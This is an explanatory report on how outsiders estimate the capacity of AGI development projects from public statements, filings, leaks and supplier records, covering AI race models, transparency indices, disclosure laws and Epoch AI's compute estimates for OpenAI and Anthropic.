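# Measuring the capacity of AGI development projects from public information

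## What is a project's capacity, and why do outsiders try to measure it?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, much as people do. GCRI has twice tried to list every project working on it. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72. Their example of the opposite, narrow AI, is Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. Many writers reserve the term AGI for systems that match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition matters more for estimating how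 near AGI is than for judging which of two projects is better placed to move towards it.

An AGI project is an organisation, or a unit within one, that works towards building AGI. OpenAI is a project in its own right. DeepMind belongs to Google, which also runs a search engine and an advertising business, so outsiders looking at Google's accounts have to guess how much of the money goes to the project.

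A project's *capacity* is its ability to make further progress towards AGI, given its resources and how well it uses them. It differs from *capability*, which is what the project's existing AI systems can do, and from *size*, which is the scale of its resources, counted in staff, spending or computing power. If a laboratory releases the best model of the year and a month later loses its leading scientists and its supply of chips, its capability is unchanged but it has lost most of its capacity. A newly funded rival with experienced researchers and a full data centre, but no model to show, has high capacity and little capability.

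Size can also be misleading. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a newsletter's review of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, lists five companies that have been able to pay for a cutting-edge model and describes three of them as getting no success for their money. The author saw dysfunction and a constant turnover of leaders at Meta. This is one observer's opinion, but if it is even roughly right, a project can have enormous resources and much less capacity than they suggest.

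### Compute, training, inference and benchmarks

*Compute* is the computing power a project uses to experiment with, train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and analysts measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or the electricity the machines use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that compute has become a popular proxy (an observable substitute) for what AI can do because people can quantify it, detect it and deny it to others, and because few firms make the chips.

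*Training* produces a model. A computer works through large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs. The first and usually largest stage, which uses general text and other data, is called pretraining.

*Inference* is running the finished model, for customers or for the project's own work. Every answer uses some compute, so a popular model can occupy many chips. Published figures for the split between training and inference differ widely. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says training took up nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity until recently, while *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference. The two figures may well cover different machines.

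A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so that anyone can compare models. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) defines it as "a formal specification of an evaluation setup". A benchmark score is evidence of capability, but what it implies about capacity is a separate question.

### The factors, and why the surveys did not measure them

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought a project's capacity was arguably more important than its size. They said capacity could depend on factors besides size, such as the talent of the project's people, its funding, its computing power and other resources, and how well its managers run it. They also included the viability of its technical approach, meaning whether the kind of system it is building can lead to AGI.

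Fitzgerald and colleagues chose not to measure capacity. They sorted projects into categories using what the projects and others had openly published, and projects often do not publicly report their talent, funding, computing power or management. Technical approach is hard to assess for a different reason. Nobody understands well which approaches are viable, and AGI experts disagree about it, so a project could publish every detail of its design without settling whether it would work. Fitzgerald and colleagues allowed that someone might assess capacity "with some degree of rigor", but left that to future work. In the meantime they used size, warning that it "may be an imperfect or even misleading proxy".

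### Who wants the measure

Forecasters want to know who will reach AGI first, and by how much. Benchmark scores show how the projects rank today, but predicting how that ranking will change requires information about each project's resources. This is why Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks what developers spend on compute. For example, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic's spending is growing faster than OpenAI's.

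Regulators want to know which developers to watch. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the past few years have been convenient for them because scaling up pretraining takes huge quantities of compute and energy, both scarce. An authority that tracks these can see who is scaling up and roughly what kind of advance to expect. Some laws therefore use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But inference can partly replace training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or draws many samples. None of the threshold regimes that the paper compares attaches any duty to inference. In *Entity-Based Regulation in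 Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models. A regulator who took that advice would need some way to measure developers, and capacity is a natural candidate.

Rivals also estimate one another's capacity. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that in April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo that put its own computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of that year. OpenAI wanted money from these investors, so its estimate is not disinterested. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, its most powerful model up to then, despite having less compute than OpenAI by OpenAI's own estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that some observers doubted Anthropic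 had enough compute to roll out so large a model effectively. The memo's single figure for each company covers both the compute for building models and the compute for serving them to customers, which are separate constraints.

Governments want to know how close the race is, and they have acted on wrong estimates before. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built fast in response. By 1961, when the Americans learned of the error, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts this episode, along with Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of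 an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern about AI, where uncertainty about the balance of power and the fear of being overtaken could set off an arms race. These examples support making good public estimates of capacity, but the best-known formal model of an AI race supports the opposite conclusion.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first true AI. It calls each team's ability to build the AI its capability, which corresponds to capacity as defined above. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capacity minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and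 another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capacity is drawn independently, with every value between zero and a ceiling µ equally likely. A team can win the race by skimping on safety if µ is low, but it gains little by doing so if µ is high, because capacity then mostly decides the race.

When every team knows every other team's capacity, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than the capacity gap between them, Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can set its safety that high, up to the maximum of 1, but going any higher would give the runner-up an incentive to lower its own safety and overtake.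 At full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80% as the gap narrows from 0.8 to 0.2.

Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capacity, even their own. This is less odd than it sounds: Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the real state of AI research in 2013, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which routes led there. All teams then choose the same safety. Shaving a small amount ε off it raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, which is worth *se* per unit of probability, and costs ε/*n* in added disasters, because the team wins one time in *n*. The two sides balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Between these extremes lies the case of private information, in which each team knows only its own capacity and takes risks if it finds that capacity low. The formulas give these chances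 of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, ceiling µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Full disclosure is worst in the two-team race with high enmity. The bottom row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues point out, where enmity and the ceiling are both low and making all capacities public is safer than each team knowing only its own. Public knowledge is usually worse because a reckless team can win if the second team is close behind, whereas with private knowledge it wins only if every other team is also weak.

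How well this applies to real projects depends on the assumptions, and Fitzgerald and colleagues identified the uniform distribution as one to check. In their data, the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. In the public case, though, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so having many tiny projects changes little, and the danger would come from two very large projects of nearly equal strength. Not every later model treats a wide gap as safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that each choose to pause or race, suggests that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might encourage a confident frontrunner to race.

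Another assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it. In their model the stronger performer is only more likely to win, and a parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds. Public knowledge then leads rivals who discover they are far apart to compete less, and those who discover they are close to cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only if decisiveness is high; in the case they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of 6. Below that, luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and openness is the safer policy. They expect decisiveness to be high where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. The 2013 warning may therefore still apply if AGI comes from scaling up present methods, but openness looks better if AGI needs a new idea.

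In both models, the teams choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the chance of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. Under some conditions, the firms hold back without a government forcing them to. Secrecy makes this less likely, because a firm that can hide its newest systems for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so gains more by abandoning restraint. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop permanently. They find that if news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But more openness does not always help in that model, because when the firms trust each other only moderately,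 faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

These two papers do not quite contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because they deal with a different kind of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have the same top speed, and each needs to see how far the other has got and whether it is still going. A firm that estimated a rival's chips and staff would instead learn how fast that rival could go if it chose to.

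## What do projects disclose, and what can they keep hidden?

An outsider estimating what a project could do next can use four kinds of public information: the project's voluntary statements about itself, compulsory filings that it or its parent company makes to regulators and stock exchanges, documents that insiders leak to journalists, and traces left with third parties, such as the firms that sell it chips, rent it data centres and supply its electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses all four to estimate the compute available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The problems Epoch ran into illustrate how each kind misleads.

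### Statements, filings, leaks and traces

Voluntary statements are often the only direct evidence, but the project chooses what to state, in which unit and when. OpenAI has published its computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether these figures cover only the computing equipment (the IT power) or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that they cover only IT power. If they cover the whole building, OpenAI's IT power is lower than the published figures by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. The figures are also rounded, so a published 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

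Some company statements reveal little about how much compute an AGI project has. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's new laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but outsiders don't know how many people Meta counts as researchers, or whether the promise covers the compute for full-sized training runs. Early in 2025, Meta also said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. This does little to limit the AGI project's possible share of AI spending, because the core business includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the spending goes to AI of any kind and 51% goes to the core business. If the core business includes all of the 30% not spent on AI, its own AI, which recommends posts and advertisements, uses only 21% of the total. Generative AI then gets the remaining 49%, which is 70%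 of the AI spending, and Meta's statement is still true.

Compulsory filings are harder to distort, since auditors check the annual accounts and companies face penalties for false figures. But they can combine AI spending with other costs. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which include most of the shared AI research but also philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. Epoch AI noticed that Alphabet's short description of this line had changed to mention only AI research and development, and inferred that AI had come to make up most of the line, at perhaps $15–20 billion a year by the end of 2025. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one sentence in an annual report. Similarly, the AI segment in SpaceX's prospectus combines the AI laboratory with the social network X. Privately held companies in the United States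 generally don't have to publish accounts at all.

Leaks can be very detailed, but outsiders usually can't check them. Two leaks about Anthropic's compute in 2025 give different pictures of how far it was behind OpenAI. OpenAI's investor memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own figure for the end of that year. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% of the $16.3 billion reported for OpenAI. Both could be accurate, since Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it by using Google's and Amazon's chips, or the two sets of figures may follow different accounting rules. Epoch used the memo as its main evidence but gave the 1.4-gigawatt figure a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, so Anthropic could have had anywhere from about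 half of OpenAI's capacity to all of it.

Traces left with third parties are useful because the project did not write them. For example, Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that these would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If Trainium2 made up half of the 1.4 gigawatts reported for Anthropic in the leaked memo, Anthropic would have been using about 58% of all such chips. That share is believable for the largest Trainium2 customer outside Amazon, so it gives the memo some support. A share above 100% would have counted against the memo.

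A supplier's records show what it delivered, but a delivered chip may sit in a warehouse for months. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it later cut to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips after cloud companies had received them. Epoch's central estimate is that only 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. Satellite images and power figures for known sites help show how many chips are running, but like supplier records, they don't show who is using them.

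### Reading a supplier's accounts

US accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, though not necessarily by name. Readers can therefore learn something about Meta's purchases from its suppliers' accounts.

CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It reported that one customer accounted for 45% of this, another for 20%, and no other for more than 10%. The largest customer had also provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, which suggests it is Microsoft, historically CoreWeave's dominant client. The second largest is probably OpenAI, which signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave during 2025. If both identifications are right, Meta paid at most 10% of the quarter's revenue, or $200 million, which is $800 million a year at that rate.

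Meta had agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. The $800 million is about a third of that, so at most about a third of the contracted capacity was in use. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid around $1.34 an hour to rent one H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. At that price, $800 million rents about 68,000 H100e for a year. Epoch's central estimate for Meta's whole laboratory is close to a million H100e, so CoreWeave can have supplied only a small share.

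The weak point is the identification of the customers. Epoch calls it almost certain, but if Meta were the customer with 20%, it would have been spending $1.6 billion a year and the cap would be too low by half. The cap is also a three-month average. CoreWeave was still bringing Meta's capacity online, and if most of it arrived in March, Meta could have ended the quarter paying at a higher rate. The cap also excludes Meta's contracts with Google, Oracle and Nebius, another cloud company. Epoch could only estimate these by extrapolating from the CoreWeave case. It gave a 25% chance that Meta was using no rented capacity at the end of 2025, and assumed that otherwise Meta was probably spending less than $3.5 billion a year.

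In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed to a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch thinks the company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in exactly those words. Companies often mention a customer because it accounts for more than 10% of revenue, but Nvidia's wording doesn't settle whether this one did. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, or roughly 13%. A revenue share of around 10% is therefore plausible, but the comparison is loose because the chips accumulated over several years and the revenue is for a single year.

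### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders would not need to estimate these figures if developers published them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, launched in 2023 by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, tracks how much developers publish. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can serve many different uses. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, mostly about its flagship model, and award a point for each adequate disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition, which was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame covered its results in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

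| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Companies that wrote their own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers compiled all of them |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 contacted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 contacted |

The rise and fall is partly due to changes in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write reports about themselves, in which companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the test. Of its 100 indicators, only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. But companies also became less willing to take part, as the last column shows, and some withheld information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the number of operations used to train its model (6 × 10^23) and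 the energy used, but in 2025 it disclosed neither.

The indicators relevant to capacity are among the 34 that the Index calls upstream, which cover the resources that go into a model. Twenty are about data: where the developer got it, how much there is, and how the developer pays and treats the workers who produce it. Nine are about compute. They include the compute for the final training run, the total including experiments, the type and number of chips, the length of the run, the cloud provider, and how the developer divides compute among its teams. Two more cover what the model cost and how the company organises the employees who build it.

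Companies answer these questions least. Wan and colleagues found an average upstream score of 9.2 out of 34, and a median of 6. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3, and the French developer Mistral scored 0. The only upstream fact that a large majority disclosed was the name of their compute provider, which 9 of the 13 companies gave. Of the five developers that Epoch tracks, four rank in the middle overall because they reveal more about matters such as usage policies, and xAI is joint last.

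A high score is weak evidence that a project is strong. IBM leads with 95 points and is not one of the developers that Epoch tracks. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many upstream points as the rest, so the score seems to depend heavily on who the customers are. Even a perfect upstream score would leave capacity largely unknown, because the indicators cover what went into one model that the company has already released, not what it has available for the next one. A company can also earn a point without giving a number, by explaining that its cloud provider holds the information and naming that provider.

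### What the law makes developers reveal

Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will make companies more open about several of these subjects and suggest that governments may have to intervene. Some governments have done so, but they share little of the information they collect.

| Law | What anyone can read | What only authorities see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training; the Commission's list of models that pose "systemic risk" | On request: training compute, training time, energy use and details of the data |
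| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from models in internal use; reports of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's safety framework | Reports of safety incidents |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose their capacity. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union must keep technical documentation, including the number of operations used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also notify the Commission when a model passes the Act's compute threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers that break them. The public learns much less. If the Commission lists a model as posing systemic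 risk, outsiders can infer that it probably passed the threshold, but not by how much.

Many developers have also signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about the use of their models. Signing doesn't seem to have made developers much more open about their inputs.

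California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with safety rather than resources. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Officials could learn something about unreleased models from these summaries, but California exempts the summaries from its public records law. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may make some leaks more likely.

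New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also address disclosure. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to state its total compute, research staff or spending, even in confidence. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed that anyone with a very large computing cluster report its location and total computing power to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Although the figures would have gone to officials and not to the public, the order shows that a government can ask about capacity directly.

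### Projects that nobody has heard of

Fitzgerald and colleagues tried to estimate how many projects were not publicly known. They looked up projects' websites in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and found six projects that had been active in 2017 but had no public site until later. By then they knew of at least 70 projects active in 2017, so about 9% had lacked a public site that year. Some may have been in "stealth mode", deliberately keeping quiet while they developed something, and others may just have been slow to put up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more projects might be hidden in 2020.

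This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the method misses projects that never became public, such as one that worked in secret and then closed. But secrecy was the smaller problem. The 2020 survey found 25 projects active in 2017 that the first survey had missed, and only six of those had been hidden. The other 19 had apparently been public. Most of the projects new to the 2020 list turned up when the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

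A small project can stay hidden. Five people can work from home and rent a few chips from a cloud company, and a customer that spends a million dollars a year will never appear in CoreWeave's accounts. A project at the frontier is harder to hide because it needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. OpenAI's stated capacity at the end of 2025 was nearly 15 times that. The same paper cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to check one by one.

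However, power use won't always reveal a large data centre. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government could in principle run a large data centre without using the public grid. Chips are also becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continued for five years, the same amount of computing would need only about 12 megawatts, and a site of that size would be much harder to detect. This would do more to hide a project that stays at today's scale than one that tries to keep up with the frontier, where the largest sites keep growing.

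Another approach is to count chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce an international agreement on AI, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably also be traced, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for and limit any hidden cluster to that size. The paper concludes that a facility of 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can fully rule one out. It recommends adding incentives for whistleblowers, because a site of that size needs many people to build and run it.

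A limit of one million chips does not rule out a large secret project. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the missing chips could support a project of roughly that size if they were modern and all in one place. They are far more likely to be scattered among many owners. The reduction from 4.5 million to one million also relies on a judgement about what further tracing would find, and the limit would be several times higher without it.

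Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal what the owner does with it, either. Epoch's 90% interval for DeepMind's share of Google's working AI chips runs from 32% to 67%. Epoch's central estimate for those chips is 3.4 million H100e, so the interval spans about 1.2 million H100e. That is about as large as the estimate for all the chips in the world that are unaccounted for. A large company could hide a secret project more easily in a known data centre than in a secret one.

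Governments can also hide a project by classifying the work and ordering suppliers to keep quiet. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They noted that such a programme might well be classified, and they excluded secret military projects from their survey.

### Silence as evidence

Secrecy can itself reveal a project. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response. Papers on nuclear fission had also largely disappeared from the American journals, and the leading American physicists, who had been publishing quickly on the subject in 1939, seemed to have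 dropped it. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to warn him. He was right. American physicists had set up a committee in 1940 to hold back papers of military value. Stalin's government also had an earlier warning from its spies, who had sent reports on the British bomb project.

The inference worked because silence was so unusual. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the silence would be with a secret project, divided by how likely it would be without one. For fission in 1942 this ratio was high, because a field that had been producing a stream of papers doesn't normally stop all at once, and the war alone could not easily explain why one subject had vanished while others went on. Even so, Flerov could infer from the silence only that an American project existed, and not its capacity,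 such as how large it was or how far it had got.

With AI companies, the ratio is usually close to 1. Most of them keep their training compute and data private whatever they are working on, as the upstream scores in the Transparency Index show, and often for ordinary reasons. When Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on themselves, one replied that its team was too busy and another that it didn't consider itself an AI developer. AI21 Labs' decision to stop reporting its training compute is likewise poor evidence of a secret breakthrough. Anyone trying to repeat Flerov's inference today would have to find a subject on which a laboratory still publishes regularly, and notice when the papers stop.

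## How much computing power does a project have?

Compute leaves more evidence than any other part of a project's capacity, because chips have to be manufactured, supplied with electricity and paid for. An estimator must first decide which chips to count, since the numbers a company owns, rents and uses for its AGI project can be very different.

### Chips owned, rented and used

Google owned chips equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It rents many of these chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising. OpenAI owned almost no chips and rented them from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A ranking by ownership would put Google far ahead and leave OpenAI out, even though OpenAI may well have had more compute for its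 work than Google DeepMind.

Rental contracts are also a poor guide, because many are for capacity that nobody has delivered yet. In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the prospectus a company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and none of these could help it train a model that summer. Ownership may become more informative, since the prospectus also includes plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

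A project's capacity depends on how many running chips it can use. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. SpaceX still owned the chips, but they were now available to a rival instead of its own AGI project, SpaceXAI.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates compute by user as well as by owner. It converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) using their rated 8-bit speed, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. A chip counts as used if the project has it available, even if it is sometimes idle.

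Some chips are hard to assign to a single project. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on machines that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total and estimates that they would add at most about 25%. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models in a similar way, but Anthropic pays for those machines, so Epoch includes them. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Including them may slightly overstate Anthropic's capacity, since the cloud companies run these machines for their own customers and Anthropic can't necessarily switch them to research.

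### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years as electrical power. Epoch AI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI gave for the end of 2025. The largest uncertainty is whether this figure covers only IT power or also includes cooling. Epoch AI favours IT power, partly because including cooling would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. It also thinks OpenAI's figure is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. After all adjustments, its central estimate is 1.95 gigawatts of IT power.

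The next step is to work out which chips used this power. OpenAI hasn't published a list, but it rented mostly Nvidia chips, on multi-year contracts. Epoch therefore assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips, and that the capacity it added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales at the time. Each model's share of that mix has to be its share of the power, not of the number of chips. Suppose Nvidia sold a million chips that need 1,500 watts each and a million that need 1,000 watts each. The first model accounts for 60% of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, 60 megawatts would go to that model.

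Most of OpenAI's capacity was new, since it had only 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. This makes the result sensitive to how long a chip takes to start running after Nvidia sells it. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation around the end of 2024. If chips took six months to install, the ones OpenAI added in 2025 included fewer Blackwells and more chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Epoch allows for a delay of between one and a half and six months.

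The number of chips a megawatt can run depends on how much power each chip uses. An H100 uses 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power, and a GB200, a Blackwell chip, uses 1,833. Epoch adds about 14% for other computing equipment, which brings these to roughly 1,450 and 2,090 watts. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s supplies about 1,210 H100e, roughly 1.75 times as much as a megawatt of H100s.

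OpenAI's whole mix averages about 890 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts give 1.74 million H100e. The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million. It extends proportionally further below the estimate than above it because OpenAI's figure may have included cooling.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending was rising fast, so the rate in December 2025 was well above the year's average. If spending grew steadily, by a factor of 2.4 a year, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year by the end of December. At around $1.70 per H100e per hour, that pays for 1.64 million H100e, which is Epoch's central estimate by this method, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

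The agreement matters because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts had included cooling, the power method would give too many chips but the spending method would not. If OpenAI had paid unusually high prices, only the spending method would be wrong. Two unrelated mistakes could still produce the same answer by chance, but that is less likely than either mistake alone.

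The two estimates aren't fully independent, though. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch explains that it favours the IT power reading partly because it fits the spending estimate better, so the second method helped settle the largest doubt in the first. The methods also agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from power is 384,000 H100e and the estimate from spending is 506,000. Comparing them also wouldn't reveal an error they share, such as leaving out the Microsoft machines if these ought to count.

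### Anthropic's power and Anthropic's bills

The leaked memo put Anthropic's electrical power at about 75% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Late growth, cheaper chips and different accounting could explain the gap, and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may also have done less work per watt.

The prospectus, which came out after Epoch's estimate, makes it easier to test whether Anthropic's growth came late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. If the reported $6.8 billion for the whole year is right, it spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much. At that rate of growth, it was spending about $12 billion a year by the end of December, half of OpenAI's $24 billion.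 Continued growth at the same rate would bring its spending to $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, close to the $8.95 billion in the prospectus. So Anthropic's growth did come late, but this only raises the 42% to about 50%.

A megawatt of electricity provides less computing power when the chips are less efficient. Epoch AI assumes that 52% of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide the equivalent of 754 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. Multiplying the average, 865, by Epoch's central value for Anthropic's power, 1,377 megawatts, gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

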